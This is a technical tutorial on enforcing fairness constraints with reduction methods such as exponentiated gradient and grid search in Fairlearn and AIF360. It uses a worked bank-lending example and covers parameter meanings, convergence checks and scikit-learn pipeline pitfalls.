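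In the bank's data, each group's share is 0.5. The model selects group A more often, so group A's multiplier is positive. If the multipliers are +0.3 for group A and −0.3 for group B, they sum to zero, and the extra cost of approval is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in group A and −0.6 in group B. Doubling the multipliers to ±0.6 doubles the extra costs to ±1.2.

| Borrowers | Number | Label and weight at ±0.3 | Label and weight at ±0.6 |
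|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | Approve, 0.4 | Refuse, 0.2 |
| Group A, defaulted | 40 | Refuse, 1.6 | Refuse, 2.2 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | Approve, 1.6 | Approve, 2.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 60 | Refuse, 0.4 | Approve, 0.2 |

At ±0.3, all the labels match the recorded outcomes, but refusing a reliable borrower now counts four times as much in group B as in group A. At ±0.6, the added penalty for approving someone in group A exceeds the penalty for wrongly refusing a reliable borrower, so the labels of reliable borrowers in group A flip to "refuse". The labels of defaulters in group B flip to "approve". The flipped labels have low weights because the penalties for the two decisions are nearly equal.

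In Fairlearn, the constraint object's `signed_weights` function does this calculation. The sign of each value gives the label, and its size gives the weight. At ±0.3, for example, reliable borrowers in group A get +0.4 and defaulters in group A get −1.6. The Fairlearn guide describes using these values to relabel and reweight samples.

Suppose the bank's learner can produce only two models, the original one and a second one that treats group B more generously:

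| | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: repaid / defaulted, approved | 48 / 8 | 37 / 3 |
| Group B: repaid / defaulted, approved | 24 / 6 | 36 / 18 |
| Selection rates, A / B | 56% / 30% | 40% / 54% |
| Error rate | 21% | 24% |
| Weighted errors at ±0.3 | 45.6 | 27.6 |

On unweighted data, the learner would choose the original model, which makes 42 errors, over the second model, which makes 48. With the weights for ±0.3, the original model's errors add up to 12 × 0.4 + 8 × 1.6 + 16 × 1.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 45.6, and the second model's to 27.6. The learner therefore chooses the second model without being given the fairness constraint. But the second model overshoots, since group B's selection rate is 14 points higher than group A's.

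If a model estimates each person's chance of repayment and can tell the groups apart, the weights set an approval cutoff for each group. The model minimizes the expected cost by approving people whose chance of repayment is above (1 + δₐ)/2. With no extra cost, the cutoff is 50%. At ±0.3, it is 80% in group A and 20% in group B. At ±0.6, it is 110% in group A and −10% in group B, so the model would refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B.

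A model that doesn't take the group as an input has to approximate these cutoffs through the other features. The reduction needs the sensitive feature to compute the weights, but the finished classifier needs it only if the bank made it an input.

Dividing by pₐ gives smaller groups larger shifts. If group A made up 90% of the data, multipliers of ±0.3 would raise the cost of approval by 0.33 in group A and lower it by 3 in group B. Every defaulter in group B would then get the label "approve" with a weight of 2.

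### Costs for other constraints

For equalized odds, the extra cost depends on the outcome as well as the group. A person in group a with outcome y gets

δ(a, y) = λ(a, y)/p(a, y) − (sum over groups of λ(·, y))/p(y)

where p(a, y) is the share of all people in that group with that outcome, and p(y) is the share of all people with that outcome. Reliable borrowers make up 30% of the bank's data in group A and 20% in group B. If their multipliers are +0.1 and −0.1, the extra costs are 0.33 and −0.5, and their weights become 0.67 and 1.5. Defaulters have their own multipliers. If those are zero, the defaulters keep a weight of 1.

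Error rate parity applies the extra penalty to wrong decisions instead of approvals, so everyone in a group gets the same weight, 1 + δₐ, whatever their outcome. The group with the higher error rate gets more weight, and labels flip only if δₐ falls below −1.

The reduction can also minimize an error rate that weights false positives and false negatives differently. In Fairlearn, the user sets the two costs in `ErrorRate` and passes it as the `objective`. If a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, the weights at ±0.3 become 5.6 for defaulters in group A and 4.4 for defaulters in group B, while those for reliable borrowers stay at 0.4 and 1.6.

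### How the multipliers change from round to round

The method keeps a score θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. It turns the scores into multipliers with λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
2. It computes labels and weights from the multipliers and trains a model, hₜ.
3. It averages all the models and all the multipliers so far, and stops if the averages are close enough to an equilibrium.
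4. Otherwise, it adds η × (γₖ(hₜ) − cₖ) to each score, where η (eta) is the learning rate.

A constraint's score rises when it is violated and falls when it is satisfied. The exponential in step 1 gives the algorithm its name, exponentiated gradient. The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary constraint that always holds exactly. It absorbs the rest of B, so the Lagrange multipliers can sum to less than B when the constraints are satisfied.

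With Fairlearn's defaults, B is 100, the learning rate starts at 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.01. Demographic parity for two groups has four constraints, so each multiplier starts at 100/5 = 20. The two multipliers for each group cancel, and the first model is therefore the one the bank would have trained anyway. If the learner can choose only between the two models above, the first five rounds go as follows:

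| Round | Combined multiplier, group A | Model chosen | Group A's rate minus overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Original | +13 points |
| 2 | 0.10 | Second | −7 points |
| 3 | 0.05 | Original | +13 points |
| 4 | 0.15 | Second | −7 points |
| 5 | 0.10 | Second | −7 points |

Group B's combined multiplier is the same number with a minus sign. Training switches from the original model to the second as the multiplier rises past 0.075, where the two models have the same objective value.

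The average of the models from all five rounds satisfies the constraint, although no single round produces a model that does, and running more rounds wouldn't change this. The average is a mixture that uses the original model with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. The gap between the groups' selection rates is 0.4 × 26 − 0.6 × 14 = 2 points, which puts each group exactly one point from the overall rate. The mixture's error rate is 22.8%.

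Fairlearn stores the models in `predictors_` and their probabilities in `weights_`. It can draw a different model for each applicant, so an applicant approved only by the second model has a 60% chance of getting the loan.

### When to stop

The stopping test asks how much either player could still gain. Let Q̂ be the average of the models so far and λ̂ the average of the multipliers. The method computes two numbers:

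- how far L would fall if the model player switched from Q̂ to its best response to λ̂
- how far L would rise if the multiplier player switched from λ̂ to its best response to Q̂

To decide when to stop, the method calculates how much the model player and the player that sets the constraint penalties could each gain by switching to their best response while the other stays fixed. The larger of these two gains is the gap, and the method stops when the gap is at most a threshold ν (nu). Finding the model player's best response takes another call to the learner, so one round can require more than one training run.

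A large B makes this test strict. If B is 100 and the mixture exceeds one constraint's tolerance by 0.001, the multiplier player can add 0.1 to L by assigning all of B to that constraint.

Fairlearn speeds up the search with a step that is not in the 2018 algorithm. The plain average gives every round the same weight, including early rounds with poor prices. After each round except the first, Fairlearn also solves a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It looks for the probabilities wⱼ that minimize

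Σⱼ wⱼ × err(hⱼ) + B × (largest amount by which the mixture exceeds a tolerance)

over all the models trained so far. The error and violations of each model are already known, so choosing the probabilities takes no training. In the example, the plain average after two rounds is half and half, which leaves a gap of 6 points between the groups. The linear program can already choose 0.4 and 0.6 at that point.

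The linear program also produces a multiplier of 0.075 for each of the two binding constraints. With these multipliers, L is 0.228 for the original model, the second model and the mixture. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the gap is zero.

Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* computes the gap for both the plain average and the linear program's solution, and keeps whichever has the smaller gap. It reduces the learning rate if the gap shrinks too slowly. When the loop ends, it returns the mixture from the round with the smallest gap, which may not be the last round.

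### What the theory guarantees

The first theorem of Agarwal and colleagues limits the gap after t rounds. With K constraints,

gap ≤ B × ln(K + 1) ÷ (η × t) + η × ρ² × B

where ρ (rho) is the largest amount by which any single model can miss a tolerance. The first term shrinks as the rounds go on. The second does not, so the learning rate has to be small enough to keep it low. With the learning rate set to ν/(2ρ²B), the method needs at most

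4 × ρ² × B² × ln(K + 1) ÷ ν²

rounds to bring the gap down to ν.

The proof relies on a known property of the exponentiated gradient update. Over many rounds, the multiplier player does almost as well as it would have done with the best fixed set of multipliers chosen in hindsight. With a well-chosen learning rate, the shortfall, or regret, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks. The model player gives the best response to the current multipliers in every round. Together, these two facts imply that neither player could gain much by abandoning its average choice.

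For demographic parity, where ρ is at most 2, the theorem's worst-case limit is about 2.6 billion rounds with two groups, B = 100 and ν = 0.01. At one second per round, that would take about 82 years. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default and starts with a learning rate about 1,600 times larger than the theorem's, so the theorem does not guarantee that a default run converges. Users have to check each run for convergence.

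The second theorem concerns people who are not in the training data. Let Q* be the most accurate randomized classifier that satisfies the constraints in the whole population. If the method has reached a gap of ν, then with high probability

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^−α)

γₖ(Q̂) ≤ cₖ + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σⱼ |Mₖⱼ| × Õ(nⱼ^−α)

Here n is the number of training examples, and nⱼ is the number that fall in the event for moment j, such as membership in group A. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent α describes how fast sampling error shrinks and is 1/2 for most families of models, including linear models and neural networks. The last term in the second line depends on the size of the group, not just the size of the data set. When α is 1/2, that term is about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

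The term (1 + 2ν)/B is the extra violation allowed because the multipliers are capped. Breaking a constraint can lower the error rate by at most 1, from 100% to 0%. If each unit of excess violation adds a penalty of B, the penalty for an excess much larger than 1/B outweighs any possible reduction in error.

The third theorem combines the first two. If the user sets ν proportional to n^(−α) and B proportional to n^α, the optimization errors shrink as fast as the sampling errors, but the worst-case number of rounds grows with n^(4α). With α at 1/2, doubling the data quadruples that worst-case number.

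These results explain how the errors shrink but do not give the bank a usable margin. They assume that the tolerance for each constraint includes some slack for sampling error, and more slack for smaller groups. For a 95% guarantee with two groups under demographic parity, the formula calls for a slack of at least

3.7 × (1/√nₐ + 1/√n)

even if the constant for the complexity of the model family is set to zero. With 100 people in each group, that is 63 percentage points. With 10,000 in each, it is still 6.3 points. Fairlearn's default tolerance is one point for every group regardless of size, so the bank should measure the disparity on data it did not use for training.

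All three theorems also assume an oracle that minimizes the weighted error count exactly. Logistic regression and boosted trees do not, so the guarantees apply only approximately to real estimators.

### Setting the parameters

The user sets the tolerance in the constraint object and the rest in `ExponentiatedGradient`:

| Parameter | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `difference_bound` | 0.01 | Allowed distance between a group's rate and the overall rate |
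| `eps` | 0.01 | Cap on the sum of the multipliers, B = 1/`eps` |
| `nu` | Automatic | Gap at which the method stops |
| `max_iter` | 50 | Maximum number of rounds |
| `eta0` | 2.0 | Starting learning rate, as `eta0`/B |
| `run_linprog_step` | `True` | Whether to solve the linear program after each round |

`eps` is the parameter most likely to mislead users. Since version 0.5.0 it has only set B, the bound on the multipliers. Fairlearn's reference page says this, but also describes `eps` as the allowed constraint violation, which is no longer correct. In a copy of the source file from before the change, the code computes B as 1/`eps` and also subtracts `eps` from each violation when it updates the scores. According to the *v0.5.0* release notes, the allowed violation moved to the constraint object, as `difference_bound` for classification and `upper_bound` for regression.

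The reference page also still gives the old guarantee, a violation of at most 2 × (`eps` + `best_gap`), where `best_gap` is the smallest gap the method reached. That formula made sense when `eps` had both roles. The tolerance contributed one `eps`, and the cap on the multipliers contributed roughly another. With the roles separated, Theorem 2's reasoning gives, on the training data,

violation ≤ `difference_bound` + `eps` × (1 + 2 × `best_gap`)

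provided that some classifier can satisfy the constraints. With both parameters at 0.01, a group's selection rate can be about two points from the overall rate, and two equally large groups can be about four points apart. A bank that wants to guarantee a gap of no more than five points should therefore set `difference_bound` slightly below 0.015 instead of 0.025, to leave room for the excess. In practice, the excess is often smaller. The two-model example needs total prices of only 0.15 to enforce its constraint, far below the cap of 100, and has no excess at all.

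Raising `eps` to loosen the constraint is a mistake, because it only weakens the penalties and makes the result less predictable. But lowering `eps` can lengthen training, since halving it doubles B, which quadruples the worst-case number of rounds.

The same confusion affects AIF360. Its wrapper's documentation still describes `eps` as the allowed violation. The wrapper accepts the constraint as either a name or a Fairlearn object. A name such as "DemographicParity" doesn't specify a tolerance, so Fairlearn's default of 0.01 applies regardless of `eps`. To set a different tolerance, the user has to pass the object.

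If the user leaves `nu` empty, Fairlearn sets it in proportion to the standard error of the first model's error rate, because there is little point in optimizing more precisely than the data can measure. For the bank's original model, with an error rate of 21%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points with 200 borrowers and 0.29 with 20,000. Larger data sets therefore get a stricter stopping rule and may need more rounds.

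If the method reaches `max_iter` first, it returns the best mixture so far. The user can compare `best_gap_` with `nu` on the fitted object to see whether the method converged. The attribute `n_oracle_calls_` counts the training runs, which `max_iter` does not limit directly.

### Grid search

`GridSearch` uses the same labels and weights, but it trains one model for each point on a grid of multipliers and selects one of those models instead of solving the game. The selected model is deterministic, so it gives the same applicant the same answer every time.

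With two groups and demographic parity, the grid needs only one dimension. The extra costs of approval always balance out across the population:

p_A × δ_A + p_B × δ_B = 0

When the search sets the extra cost for group A, it also determines the extra cost for group B. The two groups in the bank's data are equally large, so an extra cost of 0.6 for group A means −0.6 for group B. This is the case with multipliers of ±0.3 in the table of labels and weights.

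By default, Fairlearn generates 10 grid points with multipliers between −2 and 2. It then selects the model with the lowest value of

(1 − w) × error rate + w × constraint violation

where w is the parameter `constraint_weight`, 0.5 by default. The original model scores 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.17, and the second model scores 0.155. `GridSearch` would therefore choose the second model and leave a gap of 14 points between the groups. The selection rule doesn't require the winner to be within `difference_bound`. The bank can inspect all the candidates in `predictors_` and choose one itself.

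A finer grid would not help here, because no value of the Lagrange multiplier makes the learner return a model between the two. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a deterministic classifier may be less accurate or modestly violate the fairness constraint. These drawbacks are usually smaller with a flexible learner that can produce many intermediate models, and in their tests grid search closely matched the exponentiated gradient method on new data.

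Grid search becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Demographic parity with g groups needs a grid with g − 1 dimensions, and equalized odds needs twice as many. With four groups and 10 values per dimension, that means 1,000 training runs for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds. Fairlearn accepts more than two groups, but its default grid has only 10 points, while trying just two values in each of six dimensions takes 64.

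The exponentiated gradient method avoids this problem by adjusting all the multipliers together, based on the violations it measures. Its worst-case number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Under demographic parity, going from two groups to 40 raises the number of constraints from 4 to 80, but the worst-case number of rounds increases only by a factor of 2.7.

### Predicting numbers instead of decisions

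The reduction also works for regression, where a model predicts a number such as a credit score. Bounded group loss is the simpler case. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues give each group one multiplier, which rises while the group's average loss is above its ceiling. Since the constraint and the objective use the same loss, the multiplier only changes how much the group counts. Every example in group a gets the weight

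1 + λₐ/pₐ

If group B makes up half the data and has a multiplier of 0.3, its members get a weight of 1.6, while members of a group within its ceiling keep a weight of 1. No weight is negative, so the method never has to change a recorded outcome.

If no model can meet the ceiling, the paper's algorithm detects this and returns no model. Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating that result as a diagnosis. The bank would need more data about the group, or more informative features about its members.

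Fairlearn has supported this constraint in `ExponentiatedGradient` since version 0.5.0. The Fairlearn guide describes the `GridSearch` version as a variant of the paper's method.

Demographic parity is harder to enforce for numerical predictions because it requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. For every cutoff z, the same share of each group must score at least z, which gives infinitely many constraints. Agarwal and colleagues replace these with a finite grid of N cutoffs, which changes the measured loss by at most 1/N if scores run from 0 to 1.

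For regression, the reduction then turns each person into N yes-or-no examples, one for each cutoff z, with the question "is this person's score at least z?" Answering yes moves the prediction past z, which changes the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, the change is z − y, where y is the true value. For someone whose true value is 0.6, the change is −0.2 at a cutoff of 0.4 and +0.2 at a cutoff of 0.8. The reduction adds a penalty for each group and cutoff, and the rest works as it does for classification.

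The drawback is that 20,000 records and 40 cutoffs make 800,000 examples. The paper's shortcut is to find the prediction with the lowest total loss, including the fairness penalties, for each combination of group and outcome, and then train an ordinary regression model to predict that number. This keeps the data set at its original size, but the training step is no longer exact.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, two of which were samples of 2,000 records from larger ones. The shortcuts mostly achieved tradeoffs as good as those of the exact conversion and ran much faster. But on the full Adult data, the original reduction for classification did slightly better than the regression method, even though it equalized the groups at only one cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this difference, which was statistically significant, to the shortcuts. Fairlearn does not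 include the regression method, so a bank that needs fair scores at every cutoff would have to implement it itself.

### Reweighing as a single round with fixed prices

AIF360's Reweighing also uses weighted training, but it computes the weights once from the data, without using the model's predictions. For the bank, the weights were 0.83 for reliable borrowers in group A and defaulters in group B, and 1.25 for everyone else.

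Kamiran and Calders designed the method in 2012 with demographic parity in mind. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equalized odds reduction can produce the same weights, while the demographic parity reduction cannot. In the bank's data, the equalized odds reduction computes exactly these weights when the multipliers are +0.05 for both outcomes in group A and −0.05 for both outcomes in group B. For borrowers in group A who repay, for example, the extra cost of approval is 0.05/0.3 = 0.17, which gives a weight of 0.83. Demographic parity requires the same extra cost for everyone in a group, so a weight of 0.83 for repayment would imply a weight of 1.17 for default, not the method's 1.25.

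Reweighing is therefore equivalent to one round of a reduction with Lagrange multipliers fixed in advance. It does not check whether ±0.05 was the right size. In the two-model example, the original model's weighted errors total 12 × 0.83 + 8 × 1.25 + 16 × 1.25 + 6 × 0.83 = 45, and the second model's total 42.9. Reweighing would choose the second model and stop, leaving group B's selection rate 14 points above group A's. The exponentiated gradient method would measure that overshoot and lower the multipliers.

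A model that selects both groups at the same rate on the reweighted data can still select them at different rates in practice, because the weights equalize repayment rates that differ among real applicants. For example, the earlier model that satisfies equalized odds would select half of each group on the weighted data, but its selection rates would still differ by 12 points among real applicants.

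Reweighing returns a deterministic model after a single training run. But it has no tolerance to set, so a bank that finds the remaining disparity too large has to rescale the weights by hand or use another method.

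## Connecting the reduction to a scikit-learn estimator

To run a reduction, the bank supplies a table of features, a column of 0s and 1s, the sensitive feature and a base estimator. Most of the practical difficulty is in passing the weights to the estimator and keeping each person's group matched to the right row. Some mistakes stop the program with an error, but others produce a model that runs normally without satisfying the constraint.

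### A run in Fairlearn

Suppose the bank keeps its records in a pandas data frame called `data`, with numeric features, a column for the group and a column for the outcome.

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split
from fairlearn.reductions import ExponentiatedGradient, DemographicParity

y = (data["outcome"] == "repaid").astype(int)
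A = data["group"]
X = data.drop(columns=["outcome", "group"])

X_train, X_test, A_train, A_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(
    X, A, y, stratify=y, test_size=0.3, random_state=0)

model = ExponentiatedGradient(
    estimator=LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000),
    constraints=DemographicParity(difference_bound=0.01))
model.fit(X_train, y_train, sensitive_features=A_train)
decisions = model.predict(X_test)
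```

Since version 0.4.6, Fairlearn has required labels of 0 and 1 for classification, so text labels such as "repaid" cause an error. If the bank reverses the labels and codes default as 1, Fairlearn raises no error, but `TruePositiveRateParity` then compares how often the model flags defaulters in each group (80% and 90% for the original model). The reduction therefore does not correct the 20-point gap among reliable borrowers.

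The sensitive feature is a separate argument, and its rows must be in the same order as the rows of `X`. If the bank sorts `X` after copying out the group column, the lengths still match, so training proceeds with the wrong weights. The example code in Fairlearn's *Passing pipelines to mitigation techniques* avoids this by splitting features, outcomes and groups in one call and then renumbering the rows of all three.

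That example copies the sex column but leaves it in the features, so the finished model can use sex directly. The bank's code above drops the group column first. Both approaches work technically, but a lender that isn't allowed to consider sex in its decisions needs to drop the column.

`predict` draws at random unless the user passes `random_state`. A fixed value makes results reproducible for a whole table, but it is dangerous when the bank scores applicants one at a time, because every call restarts the generator and uses the same random number. With `random_state=0`, that number is about 0.55. In the earlier mixture of two models with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the bank would then approve everyone whom only the second model approves and refuse everyone whom only the original approves, so it would in effect be using the second model alone, with its 14-point gap.

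### AIF360's two data formats

AIF360's newer interface uses data frames whose index holds each person's protected attributes. The index is the set of row labels, so the attributes stay with the rows when the user splits or reorders the table. The metrics look for groups there. The reduction, however, takes the names of feature columns:

```python
from aif360.sklearn.inprocessing import ExponentiatedGradientReduction

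model = ExponentiatedGradientReduction(
    prot_attr="group",            # a column of X_train
    estimator=LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000),
    constraints="DemographicParity",
    drop_prot_attr=True)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
decisions = model.predict(X_test)
```

For this version, `X_train` must include the group column. With `drop_prot_attr=True`, the default, the wrapper uses that column to form the groups and then removes it from the data it passes to the base estimator. The wrapper removes only the listed columns, so if one-hot encoding has turned sex into `sex_Female` and `sex_Male`, listing `sex_Male` alone defines the same two groups but leaves `sex_Female` in the training data. Related columns also stay, such as the relationship column in the Adult census data, which has values like "Husband".

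The index and column names are easy to lose, because many scikit-learn transformers return plain arrays by default. The AIF360 demonstration on the Adult data therefore rebuilds its data frames after one-hot encoding. It sets `drop_prot_attr=False` and constrains equalized odds over race and sex together, with these results on test data:

| | Logistic regression | After the reduction |
|---|---|---|
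| Accuracy | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| Average odds error by sex | 9.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Average odds error by race | 6.8 points | 2.5 points |

The average odds error uses absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out as they can in the average odds difference. The run called the base estimator 29 times.

The older interface packs features, labels, protected attributes and weights into one dataset object:

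```python
from aif360.datasets import BinaryLabelDataset
from aif360.algorithms.inprocessing import ExponentiatedGradientReduction

train = BinaryLabelDataset(df=train_df, label_names=["repaid"],
                           protected_attribute_names=["group"])
model = ExponentiatedGradientReduction(
    estimator=LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000),
    constraints="DemographicParity")
model.fit(train)
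```

The class's `predict` method takes a dataset object and returns another. The class has no `prot_attr` argument, so when the bank builds the dataset, it should list as protected only the attributes it wants to constrain.

Moving from a dataset object to the reduction loses the instance weights, which the object stores for each person. AIF360's notebook for the older interface passes these weights to the plain logistic regression. The reduction cannot receive them because the older class wraps AIF360's newer scikit-learn version, whose `fit` method accepts only `X` and `y`. Reweighing stores its results as instance weights, so a bank that applies Reweighing and then the reduction gets the reduction alone, without a warning.

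Neither interface is fully interchangeable with scikit-learn. AIF360's developers say that scikit-learn estimators generally work in an AIF360 pipeline, but the reverse is not always true. They also say that the two interfaces can give slightly different results.

### Which estimators can use the weights

Logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting all accept the `sample_weight` argument that a reduction needs. Scikit-learn's simple neural network, `MLPClassifier`, has accepted it since version 1.7 (2025). Gaussian process classifiers and linear discriminant analysis still did not accept it in that version. The quickest way to check an estimator is to call `has_fit_parameter(estimator, "sample_weight")` from `sklearn.utils.validation`.

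A model can accept `sample_weight` without responding to it fully, because the weights change the loss but some settings depend on the number of rows. In a scikit-learn decision tree with `min_samples_leaf=50`, every leaf must hold at least 50 people. The tree cannot separate 40 reliable borrowers in group B from everyone else, however heavily the reduction weights them. A bank that hits this limit can instead use `min_weight_fraction_leaf`, which sets the minimum as a fraction of the total weight.

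In a support vector machine, a sample weight rescales the parameter C, which sets how heavily errors are penalized relative to keeping a wide margin. According to scikit-learn's *SVM* example on weighted samples, the effect can be subtle. The reduction can compensate by raising its multipliers, but this may take more rounds.

### Pipelines and metadata routing

If a reduction passes a plain `sample_weight` to a pipeline, scikit-learn raises an error by default, because the argument needs a destination among the pipeline's steps. The user solves this by putting the step's name and two underscores before the argument:

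```python
from sklearn.pipeline import Pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

pipeline = Pipeline([("scaler", StandardScaler()),
                     ("classifier", LogisticRegression())])

model = ExponentiatedGradient(
    estimator=pipeline,
    constraints=DemographicParity(),
    sample_weight_name="classifier__sample_weight")
```

If the bank builds the pipeline with `make_pipeline`, scikit-learn names each step after its class in lowercase, and the argument becomes `logisticregression__sample_weight`. The AIF360 wrapper has no `sample_weight_name` parameter, so AIF360 users have to preprocess the data before calling the reduction, as the Adult notebook does, or turn on metadata routing.

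Metadata is scikit-learn's term for data passed to a method besides `X` and `y`, such as sample weights. Routing lets users specify which metadata each object should receive, and scikit-learn then passes the data through any number of nested objects. The feature is off by default and still experimental, although Stefanie Senger, a scikit-learn contributor, describes its coverage in 2026 as almost complete. Scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* guide lists the AdaBoost models among the exceptions.

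Turning routing on changes how the pipeline must be set up. The double-underscore name no longer works, and every step that could use weights must have an explicit setting:

```python
import sklearn
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline

sklearn.set_config(enable_metadata_routing=True)
pipeline = make_pipeline(
    StandardScaler().set_fit_request(sample_weight=False),
    LogisticRegression().set_fit_request(sample_weight=True))
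model = ExponentiatedGradient(pipeline, DemographicParity())
```

`StandardScaler` can also use weights, so leaving out its weight setting causes an error. Setting it to `True` would rescale the features differently in every round. Steps that cannot use weights, such as the feature selector `SelectKBest`, need no setting. They weight every example equally when choosing features, even though the reduction may have changed some of the labels.

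### Resampling, calibration and class weights

Banks often have few defaulters in their data and add synthetic ones to balance the classes, but this resampling conflicts with a reduction. If a resampler inside the pipeline turns 200 borrowers into 240, the classifier receives 240 rows but only 200 weights, and scikit-learn stops with an error. A resampler that happens to return 200 rows is worse, because the weights then apply to the wrong people without any error. In both cases, the resampler balances the labels the reduction assigned for that round, which may differ from the recorded outcomes.

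Placing the reduction after the resampler doesn't solve the problem, because the list of sensitive features then has the wrong length. The bank could resample everything beforehand and assign a group to each synthetic person, but the constraint would then be enforced on the resampled population instead of the original one. Weighting false positives more heavily in Fairlearn's `ErrorRate` objective does much of the same job without changing the rows.

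The option `class_weight="balanced"` causes a related problem. Scikit-learn multiplies the sample weights by class weights that it recalculates from the labels in each round, so the estimator minimizes a different objective from the one the reduction computed. Since version 1.7, logistic regression also uses the sample weights to calculate the class weights, so the class weights can change even when the labels don't.

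`CalibratedClassifierCV`, scikit-learn's wrapper for calibrating a model's scores, passes sample weights to the model inside it if that model accepts them. Otherwise it issues a warning and uses the weights only for the calibration step. This happens with an ordinary pipeline unless routing is on, and most of the reduction's instructions then don't reach the underlying model. Before version 1.0.1, the calibrator also left out the weights in one step when `ensemble=False` (scikit-learn, 2021).

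Even with correct weights, calibration inside a reduction does not produce real repayment probabilities. With multipliers of ±0.3, reliable borrowers in group A have a weight of 0.4 and defaulters 1.6. For someone in group A with a 70% chance of repayment, a perfectly calibrated model would give

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 1.6 × 0.3) = 37%

The reduction relies on this shift to move the cutoff, but the bank cannot use the 37% to set an interest rate. AIF360's wrapper also has a `predict_proba` method, whose output is easy to misread. The corresponding function in Fairlearn's code returns the probability that the mixture will approve the applicant, so 60% means that models with a combined probability of 0.6 would approve. A bank that needs repayment estimates should keep a separate model for them.

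### When the learner is not an oracle

Logistic regression only approximates the oracle in the theory because it minimizes log loss, a smooth surrogate for the error count, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. Minimizing log loss leads to the same decisions as minimizing errors if the model is flexible enough to estimate each person's chance of repayment accurately, but the decisions can differ if the model is a simple linear one.

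Suppose the bank has 120 borrowers, 60 in each group, and the only feature is income band, from 1 to 4. Group B is in the lower two bands and group A is in the upper two. The last two columns use the weights for multipliers of ±0.3.

| Income band | Group | Repaid | Defaulted | Total weight, repaid | Total weight, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
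| 3 | A | 20 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | A | 30 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

On the unweighted data, logistic regression approves bands 3 and 4. This makes 20 errors, the fewest possible, but selects everyone in group A and no one in group B. After weighting, the lower-error choice is approval for band 2 and refusal for band 3. An oracle restricted to a single cutoff would now approve bands 2 to 4, with weighted errors of 8 + 16 = 24. Approving only band 4 gives the same total.

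Logistic regression keeps its 50% point between bands 2 and 3, where the weighted errors are 16 + 16 = 32, because the weighted data are symmetric around the middle of the income scale. Changing the strength of the penalty on the slope doesn't move that point. As the multipliers rise further, the slope flattens, and at about ±0.42 it turns negative. The model then approves bands 1 and 2, which means everyone in group B and no one in group A.

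The reduction can therefore mix only two extreme models. To equalize selection rates, it uses each half the time, which gives an error rate of 50%, the same as approving everyone. With a true oracle for single cutoffs, the reduction could use "bands 2 to 4" two-thirds of the time and "bands 1 and 2" one-third of the time. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 67%, and the error rate would be 44%.

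A more flexible model does better still. If the bank one-hot encodes the bands, logistic regression at ±0.3 approves bands 2 and 4. This single model selects half of each group and has an error rate of 33%. It also refuses band 3, even though borrowers there repay twice as often as those in band 2, because income here is almost the same as group membership.

Regularization penalties create a second gap between theory and practice. They shrink the coefficients that would let a model treat a small group differently, so the model may respond too weakly to that group's weights. In a penalized logistic regression, multiplying all the weights by 10 has the same effect as multiplying C by 10. When weights improve a result, the cause may therefore be the weights themselves or a better amount of regularization, a difficulty raised in the scikit-learn developer discussion *RFC sample weight invariance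 properties*.

### Checking whether a run converged

Fairlearn does not warn the user when a reduction runs out of rounds, so the bank has to look at the fitted object:

```python
print(model.best_gap_, model.last_iter_, model.n_oracle_calls_)
```

Fairlearn numbers rounds from zero, so a `last_iter_` of 49 means the run used all 50 default rounds. If `best_gap_` is still above `nu` at that point, the bank can raise `max_iter` or loosen the constraint. It should also check `n_oracle_calls_dummy_returned_`, which counts how many times Fairlearn used a constant prediction because every training label was the same.

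A gap as large as 0.1 could come from an error rate 10 percentage points higher than necessary or, because the default cap on the multipliers is 100, from exceeding a tolerance by only a tenth of a percentage point. Computing the selection rates on the training data distinguishes the two cases.

A small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fairlearn uses the same learner to look for a better model. In the income example, the half-and-half mixture is balanced by multipliers of about ±0.33. With these multipliers, both extreme models have an objective value of 0.5. Logistic regression finds nothing lower, so with a tolerance of zero, `best_gap_` is 0. But approving bands 2 to 4 gives an objective value of 0.417, so the true gap is at least 0.083.

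The bank can test for this by rerunning the reduction with the same constraint and a more flexible base estimator, such as boosted trees. If the training error drops sharply at the same disparity, the first learner was limiting the result. The bank can also inspect the models in `predictors_`. If dozens of training runs produced only two or three distinct sets of decisions, that suggests the learner's decisions change abruptly as the weights change. Neither check measures performance on new applicants, for whom a flexible model may do worse.

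### Searching for hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as C in logistic regression or the depth of a tree. The best values for an ordinary model may not be best inside a reduction, so the bank should tune them with the constraint in place. Scikit-learn's `GridSearchCV` tests each value by cross-validation, training on part of the data and scoring on the rest. The wrapper exposes C as `estimator__C`, or as `estimator__classifier__C` if the base estimator is the pipeline above.

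The main risk is selecting on accuracy alone. A model that violates the constraint can be more accurate, so `GridSearchCV` will then tend to select settings under which the constraint holds less well on new data. AIF360's wrapper has a `score` method that returns accuracy, so a search with default settings selects on accuracy without warning. Fairlearn's class has no `score` method, so the user has to name a scorer.

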